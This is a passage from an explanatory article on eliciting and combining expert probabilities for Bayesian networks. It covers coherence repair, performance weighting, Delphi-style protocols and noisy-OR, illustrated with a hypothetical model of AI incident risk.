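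The rescaling also discards the initial 0.12 probability that all three experts are wrong. This may do little harm for a well-studied problem, but AI incidents have a short record, so a decision-maker might prefer to take that probability into account.

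## Detecting and repairing contradictions within one expert's answers

A single expert's probabilities often contradict each other. Suppose an interviewer has collected Expert C's six numbers and then asks for the overall probability of an incident. C answers 0.30, but the six numbers imply 0.1525. C cannot fix this by raising the probability of rewarded shortcuts alone. Even if every system's training rewarded shortcuts, the probability of an incident would be only 0.25, given the same table and a P(G) of 0.5.

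As with A's 0.7 for the root-cause query, the conflict shows up only because the interviewer asked for a number the network doesn't need.

### Asking redundant questions

If an expert compares events in pairs and judges X twice as likely as Y, and Y twice as likely as Z, then X should be four times as likely as Z. An interviewer can work out every ratio among n events from n − 1 such comparisons. However careless the expert was, the ratios will then be consistent, because the interviewer calculated the rest from those n − 1 answers.

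*Dealing with the Expert Inconsistency in Probability Elicitation* (Monti and Carenini, 2000) describes asking for the redundant comparisons too. Monti and Carenini were building a network to distinguish migraine, cluster and tension headaches. They learned from the medical literature which variables to connect but not how strongly, so they relied on one expert. The expert first chose one of six ranges for each probability, from impossible to certain. Monti and Carenini then checked which probabilities could easily change the diagnosis, and picked 12 two-state findings for closer questioning.

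In one session of about 90 minutes, the expert assessed how likely these findings were with migraine and with tension headaches, mostly by choosing between imaginary lotteries. One lottery paid out a trip to Hawaii if the patient had the finding, and the other paid out the same trip with a known probability, which the interviewers adjusted until the expert had no preference. In a second session of about the same length, the expert compared the findings in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally likely) to 9 (absolutely more likely). Eleven comparisons per disease would have been enough, but Monti and Carenini asked for all 66.

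They measured incoherence with a method that Saaty had devised for ranking preferences, the Analytic Hierarchy Process. The comparisons go into a square matrix, whose largest eigenvalue λ equals n if they fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise. This gives

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

In the example with X, Y and Z, the index is 0 if the expert says X is four times as likely as Z, and about 0.11 if the expert says X and Z are equally likely. The consistency ratio is the index divided by the average index for random answers. Saaty treats a ratio of 0.10 or less as acceptable.

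The headache expert's ratios were 0.05 for tension headaches and 0.06 for migraine, so both passed the 0.10 cutoff. But when Monti and Carenini listed the findings in the order implied by the lotteries, the comparisons violated that order in nearly every column of the matrix. They concluded that the cutoff is too lenient. That may be true, but this isn't very good evidence for it, because the consistency ratio only measures whether the comparisons agree with one another, not whether they agree with the lotteries. A safer conclusion is that passing a check within one method of questioning doesn't rule out contradictions between methods.

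Several of the expert's lottery answers also fell outside the ranges the expert had chosen at the start. Monti and Carenini showed the expert a chart of these conflicts after the questioning. The expert couldn't say which answers were better, and settled each conflict by taking the midpoint between the lottery answer and the nearest end of the range, which a formula could have done without the expert.

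Monti and Carenini judged this late confrontation ineffective and proposed showing experts their contradictions as soon as they arise. The pairwise comparisons would make that possible, but the two researchers didn't try it. They also had only one expert, and no patient records to check which set of answers was closest to the truth. The expert had warned from the beginning that it was hard to give sensible numbers for headaches, and that more refined answers would not necessarily be better.

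Questioning people in groups may also help. *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts* (*Management Science*, 1998) reports an experiment in which individuals and groups gave P(A), P(B), P(A | B) and P(B | A). Any three of these determine the fourth, so the answers can be checked against each other. For example, if A is more probable than B, then P(A | B) must be greater than P(B | A). Groups put the four probabilities in a correct order more often than individuals did.

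Correct order is a fairly weak requirement. Someone who answers 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 satisfies it, but the probability that A and B both happen is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 when calculated one way and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 when calculated the other. So the result suggests that groups are less likely to confuse the two directions of a conditional probability, but not that their answers are coherent.

### Stated probabilities as noisy measurements

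Lindley and colleagues compare an incoherent expert to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit the rules of geometry. The surveyor assumes that the true values do fit, and that each measurement contains some error. Likewise, the expert may have coherent probabilities that become distorted when the expert tries to state them. If the errors are independent, roughly normal and equally large, and the analyst has no strong prior opinion about the true values, the best estimates are the coherent numbers that minimise

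(q₁ − π₁)² + (q₂ − π₂)² + … + (qₙ − πₙ)²

where the q's are the stated probabilities and the π's are the repaired ones.

C's tables give a probability of 0.125 that R and an incident both occur, and 0.0275 that an incident occurs without R. These should add up to C's probability that an incident occurs at all, 0.30, but they fall short by 0.1475. Least squares divides the gap equally, raising the first two probabilities by about 0.049 each and lowering the third by the same amount. The repaired values are 0.174, 0.077 and 0.251, so C's answer to the root-cause query falls from 0.82 to 0.174 / 0.251, or about 0.69.

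Most of that fall comes from the smallest number, the probability of an incident without R, which nearly triples while the overall probability of an incident drops by only a sixth. This seems wrong, since someone who says 0.0275 probably doesn't mean "anywhere up to about 0.08". Lindley and colleagues suggest that log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), may be a better scale for small probabilities, because a given error in log-odds is a much smaller error in the probability when the probability is near 0 or 1. Minimising the squared changes in log-odds gives 0.180, 0.030 and 0.210, and the root-cause answer rises to 0.86 instead of falling.

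The result also depends on which numbers the analyst treats as measurements. C never stated the 0.125 or the 0.0275. If the analyst applies ordinary least squares to the seven answers C gave, all six of the network's numbers rise slightly, the probability of an incident becomes 0.19, and the root-cause answer is 0.79. This version has the practical advantage over the other two of producing a complete set of repaired tables.

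Asking how sure the expert is of each answer can make these choices less arbitrary. Lindley and colleagues had one person give a range around each probability, and used the widths of the ranges to decide which answers should change most. If C had only a vague idea of the overall risk but had thought hard about the tables, nearly all the correction should be made to the 0.30.

Redundant questions can also make an estimate more precise. In an example from the same paper, someone puts the probability of an energy crisis within ten years at 0.7. The same person puts it at 0.5 if effective new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they don't, and thinks these two cases are equally likely. The indirect answers imply 0.65, and the reconciled estimate is 0.67. If the errors are independent, the reconciled estimate's precision (one divided by the variance) is three times that of the original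 0.7. But if the errors have correlations of 0.5, the precision rises by only 50%. One person's answers to related questions probably have correlated errors, so the smaller gain is more realistic.

These repairs estimate what the expert really believes. Lindley and colleagues also describe an external approach, in which an investigator treats the stated numbers as evidence about the world. They imagine someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3. Repairing these on the log-odds scale gives 0.65 for the event. An investigator who started at even odds and thought this person a good but timid judge might conclude 0.77, because such a person gives these answers more often when the event is going to happen. Unlike the repair, the external approach requires a track record, or at least an opinion about the expert's skill.

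### The nearest coherent answers

In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi use least squares without assuming that the expert has hidden coherent beliefs. They replace the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The same formula works for a whole panel, even if its members answered different questions. An organiser can also repair each expert's answers first and then pool them, but the order of these two steps can change the result, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) discusses.

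Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues show in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that this kind of repair never worsens the Brier score, which is the squared difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), summed over the events. This holds because the coherent sets of answers form a convex region that includes every possible outcome, and moving from a point outside a convex region to the nearest point in it never takes you farther from any point inside it.

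For example, repairing C's three numbers lowers the score from 0.106 to 0.099 if no incident occurs. The score falls by the same 0.007 if an incident does occur, with or without R.

However, the guarantee covers only the total for the repaired numbers. If no incident occurs, the probability of an incident without R gets worse, since the repair raised it from 0.0275 to 0.077. The guarantee also doesn't cover ratios, and the root-cause answer is a ratio. If C's tables were right and only the 0.30 was a mistake, the first repair moved that answer from the correct 0.82 to 0.69.

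Finding the coherent set of probabilities nearest to the original answers is NP-hard in general, and Osherson and Vardi's program took hours on a large panel. Predd and colleagues speed this up by repairing the probabilities of small groups of related events, such as "p", "q" and "p and q", and cycling through the groups until the probabilities stop changing. Their method took about ten seconds for 1,598 events and under 0.6 seconds for individual judges. The result is coherent within each group but not necessarily overall.

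People seem to need help keeping their probabilities coherent. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the probabilities of simple and compound weather events. No student's answers were coherent, although there were coherent answers close to the ones they gave.

Predd and colleagues tried their method on five sets of forecasts, by business students, other students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Repairing each person's answers separately improved the average Brier score in every set, for example from 0.309 to 0.273 for forecasts about stocks. It also widened the average gap between the probabilities given to true events and those given to false ones in all five sets, from 0.064 to 0.109 for the stock forecasts. The wider gap is more informative than the better Brier scores, which the proof already guaranteed. The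 stock forecasts were still poor after the repair, since answering 0.5 to every question would have given a better Brier score of 0.25.

### Giving coherent experts more weight

An organiser can also give less weight to experts whose stated answers are further from their repaired ones. For C's three numbers, this distance is the square root of 3 × 0.049², or about 0.085. If the weight is e^(−10 × distance), C gets 0.43 and a perfectly coherent colleague gets 1. This method requires answers to logically related questions, but no track record. Organisers have to ask everyone the same redundant questions, because an expert who answered only the six basic ones would automatically get full weight.

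Such weights improved group forecasts of sports and economics in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, and of US presidential elections in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues repaired everyone's answers before applying weights, so any further gain came from the weights alone.

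*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports experiments in which 58 students judged the probability of statements in 60 related sets. One set stated that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. Giving more weight to students whose answers were more coherent reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. This worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People who see the statements together can make their probabilities add up without knowing the answer, but when the statements are far apart, those who stay coherent are more likely to know it.

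In the second data set, 2,858 participants judged probabilities about two species of turtle, and the weights reduced error by up to 38.0%. But the participants had enough information to calculate the right answers with Bayes' rule, so coherence and accuracy required almost the same skill. Both percentages are also the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting formula.

Weights based on a person's coherence on other questions helped much less, and they hardly helped at all when the Moon-type statements appeared together. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to everything, which was coherent but wrong. Under the strictest weighting, larger groups sometimes did worse than groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of these people.

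I expect the gains to be smaller for incident models. Nobody knows the probability of an incident the way some people know who first walked on the Moon, so an expert's answers may be coherent only because the expert checked the arithmetic.

### When to go back to the expert

A formula treats C's contradiction as a measurement error, but C may have had a reason for saying 0.30. The table compares the formulas with three explanations C might give.

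| What changes | P(I) | P(R given I) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the three probabilities | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Least squares on their log-odds | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Least squares on all seven answers | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| C withdraws the 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| C decides both causes are more common, at 0.82 each | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| C was counting incidents from a third cause | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The last row assumes that the third cause is independent of the other two and would produce an incident by itself in about 17% of systems. In that case the diagram is incomplete, and adjusting its existing numbers won't fix it. C might also have used "incident" more broadly in the seventh question than in the table. If so, the interviewer should reword the question.

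Lindley and colleagues accept that an analyst could often just ask people to resolve their own contradictions, but argue that an explicit model draws attention to what a sensible resolution needs, especially how precise each answer is. The headache expert's habit of splitting the difference gives their argument some support, since it suggests that people asked to choose between two numbers long after giving them may do no better than average them.

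It seems better to ask the expert during the interview what they had in mind for each answer. This is worth the time whenever the contradiction could noticeably change the root-cause answer, as C's does. A formula is good enough for a set of probabilities that adds up to 0.98, or for a panel with thousands of answers, too many to review by hand. If C is no longer available, the analyst can still try several repairs and report the full range of results, here 0.69 to 0.86.

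## Experiments that compare ways of combining experts

A formula can make an expert's answers coherent, but researchers need questions whose answers they can check to learn which procedure gives accurate answers. Most of their tests involve estimating single quantities, such as a count or a percentage. Very few involve estimating the rows of a conditional probability table. In the main experiment where people reasoned back from evidence to causes, the researchers gave them the probabilities in advance.

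### Scoring experts on seed questions

A seed question is one whose answer the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a food poisoning study that asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The usual advice is to ask about the future rather than the past, and about the experts' own field rather than a neighbouring one, though such questions are harder to write.

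The best-known method that uses seed questions is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

1. Each expert answers the seed questions and the real questions in the same form, typically with three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
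2. The analyst scores each expert's calibration on the seed questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers fall between the low and high values, half of them on each side of the median. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The analyst scores information, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores and drops any expert whose calibration is below a cutoff, chosen so that the pool does as well as possible on the seed questions. The remaining experts get weights in proportion to their products.
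5. The analyst uses these weights in a linear pool of the answers to the real questions.

The table shows the weights of three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions, before any cutoff.

| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 69% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 1% |

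The expert with the widest ranges gets the most weight. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores differ much less, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

Ranges suit quantities better than one-off events, but an interviewer can turn a row of a table into a quantity. For the second row of the running example, the interviewer might ask, "Of 1,000 systems whose training rewarded shortcuts and whose monitoring has no gap, how many will have an incident within a year?" An expert's range then shows how unsure they are of that row. The seed questions should ideally be similar, because someone who is good at estimating totals may be worse at imagining a particular combination of causes.

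### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They compared performance weights with equal weights by multiplying each pool's calibration and information scores. Performance weights scored higher in all but one study, but this test favours performance weights because they were set using the same questions that were used to score the pools.

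Organisers usually consult experts on questions whose answers nobody can observe, so researchers instead set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen started the dispute in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of his 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

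Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, two experts forecast the tosses of a coin. One gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails the weights are equal, so the weighted pool gives heads and tails 0.5 each. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only 0.32. Every omitted toss gets 0.32 in the same way, so multiplying the ten probabilities makes the weighted pool look almost 90 times worse than it is.

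The arithmetic is right, but it also shows how much one question can change the weights, which is a weakness in a study with only ten questions.

Later tests left out more questions at once. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights on 80% of the questions, so that the weights would resemble those used in a real study. Performance weights did better in 26 of their 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

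I think this settles which method gets the higher combined score, but not which one to use, because each method did better on one part of the score. In the 49 studies, equal weights had the better average calibration on new questions, at 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. In the earlier 33 studies they were about twice as informative, which is roughly equivalent to halving the width of a 90% range. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither method did badly, but someone who worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights. Cooke devised both performance weighting and the score, and co-wrote both papers.

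The weights for a particular panel can be very unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. Optimised weighting also often gives all the weight to a single expert. That expert is then a dictator in the sense of the impossibility theorems, although the method chose them for their good answers to the seed questions.

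Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts are mostly luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that every artificial expert had answers from randomly chosen members. If the real experts were equally skilled, only two or three of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. So some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences could be pure chance in about a fifth of panels.

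Ten questions are enough to identify an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value half the time, but too few to reliably separate two fairly good experts. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticise performance weighting partly for this reason, and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Asking experts for ranges can be worthwhile even if the organiser wants only a best guess and has no seed questions. In the beef example, the average of the 48 medians was 533, far above the true value of 200. Pooling the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median gave an answer close to 200, whether the weights were equal or based on performance. Across 570 questions, averaging the medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted pool of the distributions. The ratio was 1.65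 for performance weights, but this overstates their benefit because the weights were set using the same questions.

Averaging the ends of the ranges is worse still. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. This is as narrow as each expert's own range, yet both experts think the true value is very unlikely to fall in it. The method was significantly miscalibrated in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

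### Letting the experts revise

Performance weights cannot correct an expert's misunderstanding of the question or supply important evidence the expert hasn't seen. For that, the experts need to find out what the others think.

In a Delphi study, experts share and revise their judgments without meeting. *The Delphi method* (Iqbal and Pipon-Young, 2009) describes the classic version, which begins with an open round in which the panel lists the important issues. The organisers turn these into a questionnaire, which each expert answers privately. A facilitator then sends round the group's answers without names, ideally with the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their own. This may continue for several rounds before the organisers combine the final answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or stubborn person to dominate.

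Delphi has a good record for estimates of quantities and short-term forecasts. Collins's *Improving deliberation* cites a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups did better than statistical groups in 12 of 14 tests. In a statistical group, researchers combine the members' separate answers. Laboratory versions of Delphi often leave out the written reasons, so they may miss some of the benefit of a full study.

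Even anonymous experts can feel pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panellists may mistake confidence for expertise and give too much weight to the majority view. The group learns something if A's explanation leads B to move from 0.2 towards A's 0.8, but if B moves only because everyone else gave a higher probability, the answers will look more certain than the evidence warrants.

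The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds an open discussion. The experts first research the question and make private estimates, each with a range. They then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. The experts don't have to agree, so B could learn from A's reasons and still finish at 0.3. The organiser can also use performance weights instead of equal weights. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues treat weighting and discussion as separate choices in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*.

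The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, aims for a single answer that the group accepts. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and gives them a practice question. The experts describe their evidence and declare any interest in the result. Each then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to these numbers. The group discusses the curves and tries to agree on one. If they still disagree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. A and B could both accept an answer to that question without giving up their own views. The facilitator then explains what the agreed curve implies so that the experts can correct it.

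### A direct comparison in a clinical trial

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared equal weights, the classical model and the Sheffield framework on the same questions while helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Three consultants, two of whom had helped to write the grant application, answered ten seed questions about how common the disease was and how doctors diagnosed it. They answered alone, then agreed on group answers in a Sheffield meeting. To test the classical model, Williams and colleagues calculated the weights for each question from the consultants' answers to the other nine.

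| | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 48.5 | 0.18 | 2,939.8 |
| Expert 2 | 45.9 | 0.19 | 26.9 |
| Expert 3 | 40.2 | 0.29 | 24.7 |
| Equal weights | 37.3 | 0.51 | 26.6 |
| Classical model | 36.3 | 0.50 | 14.7 |
| Sheffield framework | 34.9 | 0.64 | 18.8 |

All three methods beat every individual expert on the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which depend on the whole distribution, and the Sheffield framework did best. The classical model had the smallest error in the median, and equal weights did slightly worse than Expert 3 on this measure. Williams and colleagues conclude that there is some evidence for the Sheffield framework, and recommend it when the experts have time to meet.

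The comparison used only three experts and ten questions, so its evidence is weak. It also favoured the Sheffield framework, because under that framework the experts were answering each question for the second time, with a facilitator there to explain anything unclear. A fairer test would also have averaged a second set of private answers, as IDEA does. If Cooke is right about leaving out one question at a time, the test also made the classical model look worse than it is.

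Expert 1's answers differed greatly from the other two experts' on four questions, the only ones that asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage. The classical model gave Expert 1 no weight and gave the other two 0.52 and 0.48. Without those four questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 0.45. Expert 1 may have had trouble with the scale, since the three experts' views moved closer once they discussed these questions. A formula that used only the answers would treat that kind of mistake the same as ignorance of the disease.

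The trial's real questions were closer to what a Bayesian network needs. Three asked for the probability of a positive result on the new test, given different results on the existing one. Weighting the experts equally produced probability curves with more than one peak. For one of these probabilities, 0.8 and 1 both seemed likely but 0.9 did not. In the meeting, the experts who had given lower values for two of the probabilities raised their estimates after a colleague explained how the different types of the disease mattered. They had a good reason to revise their estimates, but nobody yet knew the true values, so Williams and colleagues could score only the seed questions.

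### Groups that build whole networks

BARD is a web application in which small groups build Bayesian networks through a Delphi-style process. The US intelligence services' research agency paid for it, hoping to improve analysts' reasoning. Each member works alone on a step, such as choosing variables, drawing arrows or entering probabilities, and must publish an attempt before seeing anyone else's. Members can then discuss and revise their work, and a facilitator helps them produce a joint report.

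*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports the main test of the system. The BARD team randomly assigned 256 people to work alone or in one of 25 groups of six to nine members; 58 worked alone. The groups had two hours of online training in BARD. The individuals used ordinary office software and learned some pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks. Markers gave points for correct answers and for the observations that a good explanation should contain.

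One problem required explaining away, where evidence for one cause of a known event should lower the probability of another. People are also likely to make mistakes in this kind of reasoning when they answer the root-cause query. The groups outscored the individuals on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. On average, the groups earned 41% of the available points and the individuals earned 17%.

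The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from building networks and how much from working in groups, because it had no groups that worked without BARD. Each group also submitted only one report, which could be the best of its members' efforts. About five members per group took part each week. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people working alone would on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A group could therefore have achieved most of the smallest effect just by recognising its best member's report and submitting it.

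An earlier experiment by the same team tested BARD without groups, so it is better evidence that building a network helps. Individuals who used BARD earned 48% of the points, and those with a word processor earned 32%, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The effect was about twice as large in the group experiment, mainly because the people without BARD did much worse there. The team suggests that collaboration explains the larger effect, but the groups earned a smaller share of the points than the solo users. The two experiments are hard to compare because the solo participants worked in a laboratory and earned bonuses for good answers.

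More importantly for A, B and C, the problems supplied all the probabilities, so participants had to combine them correctly but never had to estimate them or settle a disagreement about them. BARD might stop B from miscalculating the root-cause answer, but this experiment gives no reason to think it would make B's estimates more accurate.

In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues asked people with a little training to draw diagrams for two problems, using arrows to show the causal structure. Each participant then saw six other diagrams for each problem, rated them and could revise their own. On average, the revised diagrams were better than the first attempts, and the top-rated diagrams were better still. Rating also seemed quicker and easier, so a group that disagrees about arrows might start by rating one another's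 whole diagrams. Choosing a whole diagram cannot create a loop, whereas voting on each arrow can. But each problem had a correct diagram, and the researchers had selected the six alternatives beforehand, so a real panel with worse diagrams to choose from might gain less.

### Following the largest cluster

Simulations can test the probabilities too, because the researcher knows the true network. Etminani, Naghibzadeh and Peña used one in *DemocraticOP* to test a method that ignores outliers. For each table entry, the method measures how similar each pair of experts' answers is and links the pairs that are more similar than average. It then averages only the answers in the largest linked cluster. If three experts say 0, 0.7 and 0.8, the result is 0.75, whereas the linear pool gives 0.5 and the logarithmic pool gives 0. If two clusters tie, the method uses the one whose experts were closer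 to the consensus on earlier entries.

Etminani and colleagues treated ten published networks, with 7 to 26 variables, as the truth. They simulated 10 to 20 experts for each network by adding random errors to its probabilities. Some experts were equally reliable on every entry, while others were more reliable on some entries than on others. They measured how far each pooled distribution was from the true one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. DemocraticOP came closer to the true distribution than the linear pool of the joint distributions in 19 of 20 comparisons. With fewer than five experts, neither method was clearly better, and with many experts, the two gave similar results.

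Some of this advantage comes from pooling table by table rather than from ignoring outliers. In the largest network, with experts of constant reliability, the divergence was 0.93 for the linear pool and 0.34 for DemocraticOP, but averaging everyone's tables was enough to reduce it to 0.40. In a smaller network about lung disease, averaging the tables was no better than the linear pool (0.64 against 0.61), but following the largest cluster reduced the divergence to 0.42.

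The researchers changed any answer below zero to exactly zero, which probably also helped DemocraticOP. Suppose the true probability is 0.01 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. Almost half of the experts will answer zero, which is nearly right, while the others pull the average up to about 0.10 (before the researchers rescale the answers to sum to one). The largest cluster is therefore likely to be closer to the truth than the average. The zeros also caused the logarithmic pool's very poor results in this simulation, so those results are weak evidence of how it would do with experts who rarely answer zero.

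The simulated experts also made their errors independently, so a majority was likely to be near the truth. If most of a group of real experts shared a mistaken theory, they would also form a large cluster, and DemocraticOP would discard a lone expert who was right.

It also does badly on the running example. A's 0.30 for a system with R only is an outlier, so the method drops it and averages B's 0.05 and C's 0.10 to get 0.075. It also drops B's 0.30 for a system with G only, again getting 0.075, so A's and B's main warnings are both lost. The pooled probability of an incident is then 0.14, lower than A's, B's or C's own estimate, and the root-cause answer is 0.85, higher than any of the five pooling procedures gave.

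## Tests of shortcuts for filling large probability tables

Every pooling method needs experts' probabilities, but few experts have time to fill in a large table. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, describe two studies that collected full tables. Five experts on food security in the Australian state of Victoria each estimated 48 probabilities for one variable with three causes, plus a lower and an upper bound for each probability. Ten experts on pollinating insects gave 16 probabilities with bounds. Each study took about two days. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) report in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* that the insect study originally allowed more than two states per cause, but the organisers cut the number so that the experts could finish in time.

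Hassall, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating the elicitation of beliefs for use in Bayesian Belief modelling*, count more than 150 probabilities in a ten-variable teaching example about road safety. Giving that many probabilities is tiring, and they point out that experts who treat each row separately also find it hard to express how much each cause matters compared with the others.

Modellers often ask experts for a few of the probabilities in a large table and calculate the rest, but a wrong assumption about how the causes combine can cause larger errors than expert fatigue.

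### Noisy-OR and the leak

The best-studied shortcut is noisy-OR, which Pearl described in the 1980s for variables with two states. Each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, independently of the others, and the effect occurs if at least one of them succeeds. A leak term covers everything the diagram leaves out. It is the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. If the leak is ℓ and cause i succeeds with probability λᵢ, then

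P(effect) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₖ)

where the product covers only the causes that are present. An effect with ten two-state causes needs 11 answers instead of 1,024.

An interviewer can ask how likely an incident is if training rewarded shortcuts and no other listed cause is present. The answer includes the leak, so the modeller has to remove it. Alternatively, the interviewer can ask how likely rewarded shortcuts are to produce an incident by themselves, ignoring everything outside the diagram. With a leak of 0.01, an answer of 0.15 to the first question corresponds to 0.14 for the second, so confusing the two questions does little harm. With a leak of 0.10, the same answer corresponds to only 0.06.

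Some experimental evidence suggests that people find such questions easier than a full table. When the true relationship was a noisy-OR, they gave more accurate probabilities by answering noisy-OR questions than by filling in the rows directly, and the wording that excludes the leak seemed to work better. But a modeller seldom knows beforehand that a relationship is a noisy-OR. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study by Zagorecki and Druzdzel of three existing networks. In two of them, at most half of the tables fit noisy-MAX well, which extends noisy-OR to variables with more than two ordered states.

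The savings can also be modest. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* compares a hand-built network for detecting classical swine fever in pigs with a noisy-OR version of it. The noisy-OR version needed 348 probabilities instead of 470, about a quarter fewer. Blomaard and colleagues cautiously conclude that the method is usable for diagnosis.

### When two causes are worse together

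Averaging the tables of Experts A, B and C gives a probability of an incident of 0.15 with either cause alone, 0.01 with neither and 0.40 with both. Suppose the interviewer had skipped the question about both causes and used noisy-OR instead. The two answers of 0.15 already include the leak, so the calculation has to divide by 0.99 to avoid counting it twice:

1 − (0.85 × 0.85) / 0.99 ≈ 0.27

All three experts said 0.40. Noisy-OR falls short of that figure because it assumes that a gap in monitoring doesn't make rewarded shortcuts any more likely to cause an incident. That is hard to believe, since monitoring is meant to catch a system's mistakes before they do harm.

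The difference matters most to someone deciding what to fix. Among 100 systems with both problems, the experts expect 40 incidents, and closing the monitoring gap would reduce that to 15, preventing 25. Under noisy-OR, the same repair would reduce incidents from 27 to 15, preventing only 12. The shortcut therefore underestimates the benefit of fixing either problem by about half in the most dangerous systems.

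Noisy-OR does even worse when a failure requires both a bad incentive and a missed warning. If neither has any effect alone, both single-cause answers equal the leak probability, 0.01. Noisy-OR then gives 0.01 for the two together, even if the true probability is 0.40 or 0.90. Such failures may be common among the incidents that still happen, because developers add layers of protection so that no single failure is enough to cause harm.

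Noisy-OR and related models assume independence of causal influences, meaning that each cause acts through its own mechanism, which the other causes do not affect. Drury and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most of the systems they have modelled. They propose grouping causes that interact and assuming independence only between groups. Experts can often describe in words how the causes in a group combine. For example, either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to keep honey bees from foraging, so the modeller can join the two with a plain OR. In an example with six causes in three groups, this reduces the number of probabilities from six to three.

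If a failure needs two problems at once, the modeller would join them with an AND. This would not suit A, B and C, who think that either problem alone raises the risk. The two problems would instead need their own four-row table. Giving each pair its own table saves nothing when there are only two causes, but six causes in three pairs would need 12 rows instead of 64. Drury and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on a complete model. A recursive version of noisy-OR also allows for interactions, and Anand and Downs applied it to medical data in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*.

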